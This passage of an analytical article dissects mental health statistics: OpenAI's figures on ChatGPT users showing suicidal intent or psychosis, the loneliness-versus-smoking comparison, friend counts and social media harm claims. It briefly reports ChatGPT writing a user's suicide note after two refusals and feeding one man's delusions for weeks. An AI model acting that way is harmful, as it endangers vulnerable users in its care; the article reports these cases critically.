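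That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but the ratio means very little. The survey figure is the share of young Americans surveyed who reported serious thoughts of suicide over a year. OpenAI's figure is the share of users of all ages worldwide who, in a given week, typed something its software recognised as a sign of suicidal planning or intent.

Comparing the yearly share with OpenAI's weekly figure requires an assumption about how long the thoughts last. The average weekly share equals the yearly share times the average number of weeks affected, divided by 52. If each of those young Americans had serious thoughts in only one week of the year, 0.24 percent of the age group would have them in an average week. If they had them in ten weeks, the share would be 2.4 percent. Even the lower number exceeds 0.15 percent, so OpenAI's figure would not be surprising if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody's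 state of mind. The comparison is limited because most people with suicidal thoughts have no plan, and older adults may have such thoughts less often. A better one would use a survey that asked people similar to ChatGPT's users in age and country about plans in the past week.

Converting the weekly figure to a yearly one is equally risky. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives 62 million people a year, which would be right only if the flagged users were different people every week. If they were the same people every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million.

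### Cause, and the two uses of the figure

Some people counted in the 0.15 percent may have been suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have made things worse, helped, or changed nothing. The figure does not distinguish between these cases.

The question is hard to answer even for one person whose chats survive. Before her death, Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old in the NPR story, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hidden them from her therapist, her parents and her closest friend. The chatbot urged her to seek professional help and recommended a crisis line. It refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Her mother believes that without the chatbot, more of her distress would have reached people who could help. That is plausible, but nobody can test it. Someone whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line would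 look the same in the weekly count.

Some writers took the figure as evidence that ChatGPT harms users' mental health. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* called it one of the company's most direct statements on how AI "can exacerbate mental health issues", but OpenAI had estimated only how often signs of distress occur. Casey Newton was more careful in Platformer. He found the absolute numbers "disturbingly large", but noted that a mental health crisis preceded ChatGPT and asked how far chatbots trigger or worsen mental health problems.

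OpenAI used the same data to argue the opposite, calling the conversations "extremely rare". This is fair as a description of all ChatGPT traffic, most of which has nothing to do with mental health. But in a school of 2,000 pupils, 0.15 percent is three pupils every week, and few head teachers would call that extremely rare. The share also falls whenever more people join for help with spreadsheets, even if nothing changes for users in distress. A measure of ChatGPT's safety should give the shares of users in distress who got harmful, useless and good answers.

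The company's claims of improvement come closer to that, but they too are hard to interpret. OpenAI says its update cut unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 percent compared with the version released in mid-August. These are relative reductions, and the post doesn't give the starting rates. OpenAI also both wrote and applied the standard. On the difficult suicide conversations, for which it did publish absolute scores, failures fell from 23 percent to 9 percent.

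Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from an older one, GPT-4o. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but three separate kinds of test showed an improvement.

### Counting cases of "AI psychosis"

Journalists use "AI psychosis" for cases in which a person loses touch with reality after intense use of a chatbot. The phrase isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows how many such cases there are. The closest figure to a count is the 0.07 percent in OpenAI's post, or about 560,000 people a week. Landymore called it perhaps the clearest insight yet into how common such episodes are, and a caption above the article attributed them to ChatGPT.

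OpenAI instead estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. People with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder use ChatGPT too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 percent of people have a psychotic or manic episode each year and that the episodes last six weeks on average. About 0.12 percent of people would be having one in any given week. If six in ten of them typed something the software could recognise, it would flag 0.07 percent of users even if ChatGPT had made no one ill. The cases that a chatbot caused or worsened could be a small or large part of the 560,000. Some could also be missing from that count, since the software may not flag an ill user who writes calmly and articulately.

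False alarms are a bigger worry here than for suicide, because the group is smaller. If 0.07 percent is the raw flagged share, the detector wrongly flags at most 0.07 percent of healthy users, but an error rate just below that would account for nearly the entire figure. Wired reports that OpenAI's software can take into account that a user who has never discussed science suddenly claims a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. That may well indicate a delusion, but it may also be a joke or the plot of a story.

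Case reports provide better evidence of cause but worse evidence of frequency. In August 2025, after stories of such breakdowns had gone viral, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that mental health experts thought the anecdotes warranted further study. The most thorough public examination of a single case may be *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* by Steven Adler (2025), who led safety-related research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler read more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages.

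The Brooks transcripts are strong evidence that ChatGPT can feed a delusion, but they can't show how often it does. Neither could 50 or 500 such stories, because newspapers hear about the dramatic cases and nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. Collections of stories can also mislead about causes. According to Wired, many of the people in reported cases had talked to ChatGPT for hours, often late at night. Long sessions may be dangerous, partly because chatbots tend to behave less reliably as conversations grow longer. But sleeping little and talking a lot are also symptoms of mania, so some of these people may have stayed up talking to a chatbot because they were already ill.

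Psychiatric records cover a known group, the patients of a particular hospital or service, which provides a denominator, and a clinician has usually confirmed the illness. Researchers who search them for mentions of chatbots will still miss everyone who never sought care, and patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or didn't write the answer down. They may also count patients who merely had delusions about AI, as earlier patients did about radio or television. A count from such records is most useful as a minimum for one service. It can't be scaled up to a country, and a rise from year to year may only mean that doctors have begun to ask.

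For much of 2025 OpenAI could not have produced a count either. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress in conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the material, so even when software finds a disturbing chat, a person may not look at it in time.

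### What OpenAI has published since

Newton hoped OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year to show whether its changes had worked. OpenAI's next long post on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), came out in May. It calls the dangerous cases "uncommon" and reports better scores on difficult test conversations, including a 50 percent improvement in safe responses when signs of suicide or self-harm emerge over a long chat. It doesn't update the 0.15 or 0.07 percent figures.

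A series of these figures would be more informative than one. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis fell sharply in the weeks after OpenAI made a model flatter users less, and the user base and the detector had stayed the same, the change to the model would be a likely cause. But OpenAI has warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because it keeps changing its definitions. It could address this by running the old detector alongside the new one for a few months and publishing both results.

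In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Reuters reported that teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and that fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours without a break. The Reuters article does not give the share of teenagers in distress. It also does not give the period the 2 percent figure covers, and the figure would mean something different for a typical day than for a year.

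OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. It offered this as a sign that its safeguards work. Many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of long conversations and count how many pause or end within five minutes of when it would have appeared.

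## Is loneliness as deadly as fifteen cigarettes a day, and do Americans have fewer than three friends?

Two other statistics describe people's lives before they use a chatbot. These are the claims that loneliness is as deadly as smoking 15 cigarettes a day and that the average American has fewer than three friends. Critics of AI companions use them to argue that anything that draws people away from each other is dangerous, while companies that sell companions use them to argue that people need the product.

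The cigarette comparison became famous in May 2023, when US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory on loneliness and isolation. He wrote that "being socially disconnected" affects mortality about as much as smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day. An Associated Press story carried the same day by PBS (2023) applied the comparison to "widespread loneliness" instead.

Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or worse company, than one wants. Social isolation is a lack of contact with other people. A widower with a large family may be lonely, while someone who lives alone and sees few people may be content. Murthy's sentence covered both conditions and more, because the research behind it did.

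### What the 2010 meta-analysis pooled

That research is mainly the work of Julianne Holt-Lunstad, a psychologist at Brigham Young University. She was also the advisory's lead scientific author, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so the advisory is not an independent check on her findings. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (2010), which she wrote with Smith and Layton, combined 148 studies of 308,849 people, whose average age was 64 at the start. Researchers recorded some aspect of each person's social life, then tracked deaths for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 1.5 times the odds of surviving (confidence interval 1.42 to 1.59).

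"Stronger relationships" meant different things in different studies. Some asked only whether people lived alone, and for these the odds ratio was 1.19, with a confidence interval that included no difference (0.99 to 1.44). Others combined several measures of social integration, such as marriage, social network size and participation in social activities, and for these the odds ratio was 1.91. Other studies measured how much support people received or believed they could count on.

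Holt-Lunstad and colleagues describe their average odds ratio of 1.5 as a "50% increased likelihood of survival", but it means 50 percent higher odds of survival, not a 50 percent higher chance. In the average study, 29 percent of participants died. If 25 percent of the well-connected half died and 33 percent of the other half, the odds of survival would be three to one and two to one, a ratio of 1.5. But the chances of survival would be 75 and 67 percent, so the well-connected would be only about 12 percent likelier to survive. Eight more people in every hundred would die in the less connected group, which is a large difference but much smaller than most readers will imagine when they see "50 percent".

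The results also varied widely between studies. Based on the spread that Holt-Lunstad and colleagues report, the prediction interval is about 0.9 to 2.5, so a new study could find no link or one much stronger than the average.

### The cigarettes

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) illustrates Murthy's comparison with a chart titled *Lacking social connection is as dangerous as smoking*. The bar for lacking social connection reaches about 0.64, and the bar for smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day reaches 0.52. The axis is labelled "Odds of Premature Mortality" and marks zero as "no effect". An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the values must be natural logarithms of odds ratios. Converted back, 0.64 is about 1.9, and the chart's confidence interval matches the one for broad measures of social integration in the 2010 paper. HHS therefore compared smoking with the paper's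 strongest result, not its average.

The table shows the chart's approximate values on the same scale as other results from Holt-Lunstad's two meta-analyses, the second published in 2015.

| Factor | Odds ratio | Natural log, as on the chart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak social integration, broad measures | 1.91 | 0.65 | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2010 |
| Smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day | 1.68 | 0.52 | HHS |
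| Weak social relationships, all measures | 1.50 | 0.41 | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2010 |
| Six alcoholic drinks a day | 1.36 | 0.31 | HHS |
| Social isolation, adjusted | 1.29 | 0.25 | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2015 |
| Loneliness, adjusted | 1.26 | 0.23 | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2015 |
| Physical inactivity | 1.25 | 0.22 | HHS |
| Obesity | 1.20 | 0.18 | HHS |

On the 2010 average, weak relationships rank below smoking. Loneliness ranks next to physical inactivity.

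There is a case for using the strongest result, because asking only whether people live alone is a poor way to measure isolation. Someone who lives alone may have a dozen close friends, and poor measures tend to hide real effects. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues suggest for this reason that their average may be too low. But a broad measure may also reflect more illness, since a person too sick to go out will score low on work, clubs and visits.

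The smoking side of the comparison is weak too. In 2024 a reporter for the BBC programme *More or Less* traced it to a 2008 meta-analysis of 11 studies, in which light smokers had about a 50 percent higher risk of early death than non-smokers. Five of the studies defined light smoking as fewer than 10 cigarettes a day, five as fewer than 15, and one as fewer than 21, so only one could have included anyone who smoked 15. People who smoke 15 a day belong with the medium smokers, at 10 to 25 a day, who had more than double the risk of non-smokers. That increase in risk is about twice what the comparison implies.

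Other data make even light smoking look worse. A US National Cancer Institute study of more than 290,000 American adults found that people who had consistently smoked one to 10 cigarettes a day had an 87 percent higher risk of earlier death than people who had never smoked, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study: Even light smokers at higher risk of earlier death*. For those who averaged less than one a day, the risk was 64 percent higher, though this group had only 159 current smokers.

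### Loneliness itself, and illness that comes first

Holt-Lunstad, Smith and colleagues (2015) pooled 70 studies with 3.4 million participants in *Loneliness and Social Isolation as Risk Factors for Mortality*, separating the feeling of loneliness from the lack of contact. Before adjustment, lonely people had 1.49 times the odds of dying during the follow-up. Adjusting for as many other factors as each study allowed lowered the figure to 1.26 (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.53). With the same adjustment, the odds ratio for social isolation fell from 1.83 to 1.29.

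Reverse causation probably explains part of the drop. Ill people go out less, lose touch with friends and die sooner, so the illness that kills them can also cause their isolation. In the unadjusted data, the odds ratio was 1.82 in studies of patients with a medical condition and 1.34 in studies of apparently healthy people. Holt-Lunstad and her coauthors warned other researchers against relying on unadjusted results.

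That warning also applies to the 2010 figure. To keep the studies comparable, the team used the result with the fewest statistical controls from each one. The resulting average of 1.50 is close to the 2015 paper's unadjusted average for all three measures, which is 1.53. The 2015 paper's fully adjusted average is 1.30. But adjustment can also hide part of a real effect, for instance if isolation leads people to drink more or exercise less. The real effect of weak relationships could therefore be above 1.30, but 1.50 is probably too high.

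The evidence mostly concerns older people. In the 2015 data, only about one study in ten had participants with an average age under 50. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.57 in studies whose participants averaged under 65, and 1.14 in those whose participants averaged over 75. Nobody can estimate a teenager's risk from these numbers, and since few teenagers die, even a large relative increase would mean few additional deaths over seven years.

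Later studies give similar or smaller figures for loneliness. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, a meta-analysis of 86 studies of older adults, gives hazard ratios, which compare two groups' death rates, of 1.35 for social isolation and 1.14 for loneliness. In *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, Løvsletten and Brenn (2024) followed almost 18,000 people in Norway aged 25 to 69 for up to 29 years. The most isolated women died at 1.37 times the rate of the least isolated, and the most isolated men at 1.41 times.

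None of these studies could assign people to be lonely. *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* tries to get around this by comparing siblings, who share a family background, and by using Mendelian randomisation, which relies on genetic variants that make loneliness slightly more likely. People receive their genes at conception, so a later illness can't have caused the variants. If carriers also have more of some disease, loneliness may be a cause of it. The study combined these methods with ordinary observational data from UK Biobank, a British health database. It found evidence that loneliness and isolation worsen mental health, and that loneliness worsens general health, but no evidence of effects on specific physical diseases. It couldn't rule such effects out, and genetic tests of this kind easily miss modest ones. An earlier genetic study, *Elucidating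 the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation*, found evidence that a higher body mass index makes people lonelier, so physical traits can also affect loneliness.

Isolation has a well-replicated link to earlier death, which is probably partly causal, and loneliness has a weaker one. Based on Holt-Lunstad's studies, the BBC reporter estimated that the effect of loneliness is about half the size of the one behind the cigarette comparison.

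The comparison is seldom repeated with the qualification "up to". NHS Wales' *Health Risks of Loneliness* says loneliness and living alone are "as bad for your health as smoking 15 cigarettes a day", which drops "up to" and includes living alone, the weakest measure in the 2010 paper. The same page says loneliness increases the risk of death by 29 percent, but that is the 2015 figure for isolation. Even academics who called the comparison "sensationalist" in The Conversation wrote that lonely people were 50 percent more likely to die prematurely. The 2010 paper instead found that people with stronger social relationships had 50 percent higher odds of survival. The University of Michigan news release *Loneliness is making people sick. Doctors can't cure it alone* (2026) correctly refers to a lack of social connection but also leaves out "up to".

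### Is there a loneliness epidemic?

Murthy called loneliness an epidemic and cited research in which nearly half of American adults reported experiencing it in recent years (Los Angeles Times, 2023). In a survey commissioned by the health insurer Cigna, 79 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds felt lonely. *The future of U.S. social prescribing* estimates that about one-third of American adults are lonely.

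The share of people counted as lonely depends on how often they must feel lonely to qualify. *Loneliness without an epidemic* (Chowdhury, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) lists a national survey of 2,025 American veterans aged 60 and over, in which 44 percent felt lonely at least some of the time and 10 percent often did. A campaigner could call either group "lonely", though the first is more than four times as large.

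An epidemic implies a rise, which even an accurate figure for one year can't establish. To show a rise, researchers need to ask comparable people the same question over many years. Murthy's advisory includes such a trend for young adults, whose loneliness increased every year from 1976 to 2019. Most of that period came before social media, and all of it before ChatGPT, so these products can't have started the rise, though they could have added to it.

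Chowdhury and colleagues reviewed the research on American men and found no widespread epidemic of loneliness. It seemed to be increasing sharply among men aged 18 to 29 but was more stable among men over 60. They caution that researchers have studied younger men much less than older ones. So the increase that matters most to the debate on AI companions rests on thinner evidence. It is defensible to say that loneliness is rising among young adults, but saying that America has a loneliness epidemic extends the claim to older people, for whom the evidence of an increase is much weaker.

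### Fewer than three friends

In a discussion of AI companions on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in spring 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the average American had fewer than three friends and "demand for meaningfully more", something like 15. He added that AI would probably not replace in-person connections, but that people "just don't have as much connection as they want". Meta offers AI characters for people to talk to, so it would benefit from a large unmet demand for friends.

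He named no study and attributed the number to his long experience working on social media. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* describes a search for the source. The closest match was a 2024 survey commissioned by Talkspace, which sells online therapy. The survey covered only men, who had on average five "general" friends, three close friends and two best friends, so only the count of best friends is below three. The search found no support for the figure of 15.

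Zuckerberg sounded less sure than the headlines about him suggested. Wolfe's *Fewer Than 3 Friends*, in the magazine Reason, quotes him saying "I think" before both numbers, three and 15. 404 Media's version includes it only before the 15.

Better data were available from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that asked American adults about their close friends. WNYC's *How many friends do Americans have?* reports that 8 percent had none, 53 percent had between one and four, and 38 percent had five or more. The lowest average consistent with these figures is about 2.4 (0.53 × 1 + 0.38 × 5), which assumes that everyone in the middle group had one close friend and everyone in the top group had five. If the middle group averaged 2.5, the overall average would be at least 3.2. So the average American very probably has more than three close friends, and even more friends when less close ones are counted.

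Zuckerberg may have meant the median American, who has between one and four close friends. The median would be below three only if about four in five people in Pew's one-to-four group had just one or two.

Pew's respondents also don't seem to want five times as many friends. Of those who had close friends, 72 percent were highly satisfied with their friendships, though satisfied people may still want more friends.

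Pollsters often ask about close friends because "friend" alone can mean anyone from a sister-in-law to a colleague, but the word "close" tends to get dropped when the results are reported. *Americans have fewer friends than they did 30 years ago* (Lee, 2021) reports a poll about close friends but omits "close" from its headline. Confidants are an even narrower category. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues (2010) cite a threefold increase over two decades in Americans with no confidant, which had become the most common answer. The survey behind that claim asked whom people talked to about important matters. Someone who plays football with six friends every week but discusses serious things with nobody would have no confidants. A reader who takes "confidants" to mean "friends" will conclude that the most common number of friends in America is zero, whereas only 8 percent of Americans have no close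 friends in Pew's data.

Even if Zuckerberg's figure were right, the mortality research wouldn't show that a chatbot could make up for missing friends. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues excluded studies in which the support came from a nonhuman source, such as a pet. In the studies they included, how much support people received predicted survival less well than how integrated they were into a social network. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pooled 122 randomised trials of programmes against loneliness and found that they reduced it by about half a standard deviation in the short term, although the reviewers had low or very low confidence in the estimates. Some trials of AI companions also report less loneliness, but if the danger comes from having few people around, a companion could relieve loneliness without lowering the risk of death.

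## Does social media double teenagers' risk of depression, and does Instagram harm one girl in three?

In May 2023, U.S. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy issued an advisory titled *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. Its best-known claim, which comes from a single study, is that adolescents who use social media for more than three hours a day have "double the risk" of poor mental health, such as symptoms of depression or anxiety. An equally famous claim, that Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls, comes from slides that employees of Facebook, now Meta, made for their colleagues in 2019.

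### The study behind "double the risk"

Riehm, Feder and colleagues published the study in JAMA Psychiatry in 2019. They used a national survey on tobacco and health in which the same young people were interviewed about once a year. The 6,595 adolescents in the sample were 12 to 15 years old at the first interview, in 2013 or 2014. At the second, they estimated how long they spent on social media on a typical day. At the third, about a year later, they reported their symptoms over the previous year.

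Riehm and colleagues measured symptoms with the Global Appraisal of Individual Needs–Short Screener, a brief questionnaire that flags people who may need a full assessment but can't diagnose anyone. It covers internalising problems, such as depression and anxiety, and externalising problems, such as fighting or trouble paying attention. At the third interview, 9 percent of the sample had only internalising problems, 14 percent had only externalising problems, 18 percent had both and 59 percent had neither.

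The table compares heavy users with adolescents who used no social media at all.

| Daily use | Problems a year later | Ratio before adjustment | Ratio after adjustment (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 and up to 6 hours | Internalising only | 2.47 | 1.60 (1.11 to 2.31) |
| More than 3 and up to 6 hours | Both kinds | 3.15 | 2.01 (1.51 to 2.66) |
| More than 6 hours | Internalising only | 2.83 | 1.78 (1.15 to 2.77) |
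| More than 6 hours | Both kinds | 4.29 | 2.44 (1.73 to 3.43) |

After adjustment for demographic differences, past alcohol and marijuana use, and mental health problems at the first interview, the ratio reached 2 only for adolescents who had both kinds of problem. For internalising problems alone, which are closer to what most people mean by depression and anxiety, it was 1.6 or 1.8. The confidence intervals for those two figures include 2, so a doubling is possible, but so is an increase of just over 10%. Heavy use had no significant link with externalising problems alone.

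Murthy's wording fits the adolescents with both kinds of problem, who did have symptoms of depression or anxiety, but it leaves out their behavioural problems. It also doesn't mention that the comparison group was teenagers who used no social media. They made up only 17 percent of the sample and may differ from other teenagers in many ways, such as having stricter parents.

### From a ratio to extra cases per hundred

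The ratios in the table are relative risk ratios. Each one compares groups by how many adolescents have a given problem for every adolescent with neither problem. Like odds ratios, these ratios overstate the relative risk.

To convert these ratios into cases, suppose that 100 non-users include 7 with only internalising problems, 10 with both kinds, 14 with only externalising problems and 69 with neither. These starting figures are assumptions, mostly set somewhat below the sample's averages because non-users reported fewer problems. For three to six hours of use, the 7 is multiplied by 1.60 and the 10 by 2.01, while the other two groups stay the same. The total is now 114.3, so each group is divided by 1.143 to return to 100 adolescents. The same steps with 1.78 and 2.44 give the last column.

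| Per 100 adolescents | No social media | 3 to 6 hours | More than 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalising only | 7 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| Both kinds | 10 | 17.6 | 20.4 |
| Any internalising problem | 17 | 27.4 | 30.8 |

Among adolescents who use social media for three to six hours, about 10 more in every hundred have an internalising problem, alone or with others, which is a relative risk of 1.6. "Double the risk of depression" would imply 17 more, given the starting rate. Even for adolescents with both kinds of problem, a ratio of 2.01 means a relative risk of about 1.8.

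Ten in a hundred is still a large difference. If social media caused all of it, a school with 200 pupils in this group would have about 20 more with symptoms of depression or anxiety than it would otherwise.

### What the study can and can't show

Riehm and colleagues measured social media use a year before the symptoms, which makes their study stronger than a survey that asks about both on the same day. They also adjusted for problems that adolescents had reported at the first interview, so the link isn't just due to already unhappy teenagers staying unhappy and using social media more.

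But the study measured earlier problems at the first interview and social media use at the second. A girl who became depressed between the two would count as healthy at the start. If she then spent her evenings on social media and was still depressed a year later, social media would appear to have caused her depression. Trouble at home could also lead to both heavy use and depression. Adjusting for earlier problems removed more than half of the excess risk, which suggests that better measures of teenagers' lives might remove more. However, some of those problems may have come from earlier social media use, in which case the adjustment hid part of a real effect.

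The three-hour threshold comes from the survey's answer options, which ran from none to more than six hours. Before adjustment, the ratio for having both kinds of problem was 1.39 for up to half an hour a day, 2.34 for half an hour to three hours, 3.15 for three to six hours and 4.29 for more than six. The ratio rises throughout, with no jump at three hours, so a parent who cuts a child's use from just over three hours to just under has no reason to expect the risk to halve.

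The adolescents also estimated their own hours. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, Wall Street Journal, 2021) mentions that studies have found discrepancies between such estimates and people's actual use. Random errors would mix light users with heavy ones and tend to hide a real link. If unhappy teenagers overestimate their time more than happy ones do, the errors can create a link where none exists. Logs from phones or apps would show which is happening.

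The adolescents reported their social media use in 2014 and 2015, before TikTok existed, and about one in five reported more than three hours a day. The advisory cites the doubled risk alongside a 2021 survey in which American pupils of about 14 and 16 averaged 3.5 hours. These figures don't show that the average teenager now faces double the risk, though readers will easily conclude that they do. One pupil in seven in the 2021 survey reported seven hours or more, which pulls the average up, and the apps had changed since 2015.

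Murthy also cited a study better designed to detect causes. Its researchers compared American colleges that a social media platform reached at different times, and found that the platform's arrival was associated with rises over the baseline of 9 percent in depression and 12 percent in anxiety. These figures cover whole colleges, including students who barely used the platform, so they aren't directly comparable with differences between heavy users and non-users. They do suggest that a platform's effect on a whole student body is far smaller than a doubling.

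### What happened to the claim after 2023

The U.S. Surgeon General's full advisory warns that the relationship between social media and mental health may run in both directions and that most of the research is correlational. The web page summarising it extended the doubled risk from adolescents to "children and adolescents", though nobody in the study was under 12. Good Morning America reported that three hours a day "doubles a young person's risk" of developing depression and anxiety disorders, but the study found only an association and relied on a screening questionnaire rather than diagnoses.

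In June 2024 Murthy used the figure to argue for warning labels on social media. *Surgeon General Calls for Warning Labels on Social Media Sites* (Foster, 2024) quotes his essay. By then his wording was "double the risk of anxiety and depression symptoms", with no reference to other outcomes. The next clause of the essay put adolescents' average use at 4.8 hours a day.

Meta responds to such claims by citing a federal survey in which the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024. Over the same period, Meta writes, social media use rose or held steady. This counts against the idea that hours of use alone drive the national rate. It is weak evidence about whether heavy use harms individual teenagers, because other influences changed too. Meta's comparison also starts in 2021, when the pandemic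 was still disrupting teenagers' lives.

### One in three of which girls?

On 14 September 2021, Wells and colleagues reported on internal Facebook research and quoted a 2019 slide titled "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The title is unqualified, so most people who repeat it take it to cover all teenage girls.

Facebook released the slides two weeks later, with notes describing the procedure. Every respondent answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list, about whether they had had a particular difficulty in the past 30 days. These questions weren't about Instagram. Anyone who answered yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about one of those difficulties, including whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had had no impact. The notes don't give the exact wording of the Instagram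 question.

The base was therefore girls who had just reported a body image problem. Girls who hadn't never saw the question.

The survey had 22,410 respondents, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), but most were adults, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question about body image. These girls were spread over six countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, an average of fewer than 25 per country. Facebook's sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of 150, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points.

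The campaign group Fairplay notes in *Research on Instagram and teens*, its summary of the same slides, that over half of users reported body image issues. If 55 percent of the teenage girls did, and a third of those blamed Instagram for making things worse, a rough estimate for all the girls is 18 percent, or between one in six and one in five.

Wells and colleagues also quoted a March 2020 presentation in which 32 percent of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. That figure probably repeats the 2019 result. The research Fairplay describes for the presentation was a focus group of 15, an online diary study of 10 and some interviews, none of which could produce a national percentage.

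### Facebook's reply and the critics' answer

Facebook's head of research replied on 26 September 2021 in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She pointed out that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls with body image issues, and complained that the Journal hadn't made this explicit. She was right about the figure but only partly right about the Journal. The article did say that the slide summarised research about girls "who experience the issues", and those words appear in a copy filed for a House hearing four days before her reply. But its headline called Instagram toxic for teen girls in general.

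Raychoudhury also published the girls' answers about other difficulties. On 11 of 12 issues, more of them said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Boys gave more positive than negative answers on all 12.

| Girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image issues | 22% | 45.5% | about 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
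| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |

Critics who quote only the first row leave out most of the result. But the company insists in its notes on the slides that the survey was unrepresentative and couldn't measure effects, while Raychoudhury used the same survey to write that Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling". Those weaknesses undermine claims of benefit as much as claims of harm. Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered a follow-up question about how intense their suicidal thoughts or self-harm had been, so the 38 percent in the last row probably comes from a very small number of girls. "Better" may also mean little more than distraction, since most users had used Instagram to take their minds off the problem, according to another slide.

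Wells and colleagues also reported on a second set of slides, from a survey of about 2,500 British and American teenagers. Among those with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook explained in its notes on the slides that these percentages left out everyone whose problems had not started on Instagram, which roughly doubled the figures. Only 16 respondents, which the company gives as about 1 percent of everyone surveyed, had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started there. Even that smaller share shouldn't be comforting, because about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram every day at the time, and half a percent of them would be 110,000 people. But 16 respondents are too few to extrapolate from safely.

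According to the same slides, teenagers blame Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". The claim comes from focus groups with 40 teenagers. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) concluded in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* that the company seems to have recruited them partly because they had negative experiences such as loneliness and low mood. "Unprompted" is also doubtful because, according to Facebook's notes, the discussion guide asked how social media might make someone's mental health worse. The slides also reported, to less attention, that teenagers thought Instagram was good for their mental health overall, but that those unhappy with their lives were more likely to feel that it harmed them.

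Fairplay, which was campaigning against a version of Instagram for children, rejected the claim that the Journal had misrepresented the research. The strongest support for its position comes from a different internal survey. In February 2021 Facebook surveyed 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, and 37 percent of the teenage girls reported that they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. This survey is a better source for a figure of about one in three, because the result covers all the teenage girls surveyed, not only those with existing problems, and the sample was much larger. In a survey cited in the Surgeon General's advisory, 46 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds felt that social media as a whole worsened their body image, while 14 percent felt that it helped.

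Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, cite both the one-in-three and 37 percent figures without explaining how small the first sample was or how Facebook selected it. They argue that reported benefits don't show that a product is safe, since many teenagers would also report benefits from alcohol. This is a fair reply to Raychoudhury, because a benefit to one girl doesn't undo harm to another. But "worse" could mean anything from a moment's envy to an eating disorder, and none of these surveys can distinguish between them.

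The girls' answers also cannot show that Instagram caused harm, because a girl can describe how she felt after scrolling but not how she would have felt that month without the app. Yet Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, told senators that they proved the company's "profit optimizing machine is generating self-harm and self-hate", as NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) reports. Facebook was better placed than anyone to find out whether Instagram caused harm, because it could run randomised trials on the app itself. It tested hiding the number of likes, and its employees saw no change in overall measures of well-being.

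### Carrying the numbers over to AI

People who want limits on AI companions often argue that governments acted too late on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake with chatbots. They cite the doubled risk of depression and the one girl in three as evidence of what chatbots will do. This assumes, among other things, that the two figures measure harm caused by social media.

It also assumes that the harm works in a similar way. Instagram's researchers thought social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat because Instagram centres on bodies and lifestyles. If the result may not carry over to Snapchat, it is a poor guide to chatbots, which don't show users their classmates' photos. Other possible harms apply more easily to chatbots, such as lost sleep, less time with friends, and designs that keep people using a product for longer than they want. The finding that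 unhappy teenagers fared worse could plausibly hold for chatbots too, but researchers would have to test this.

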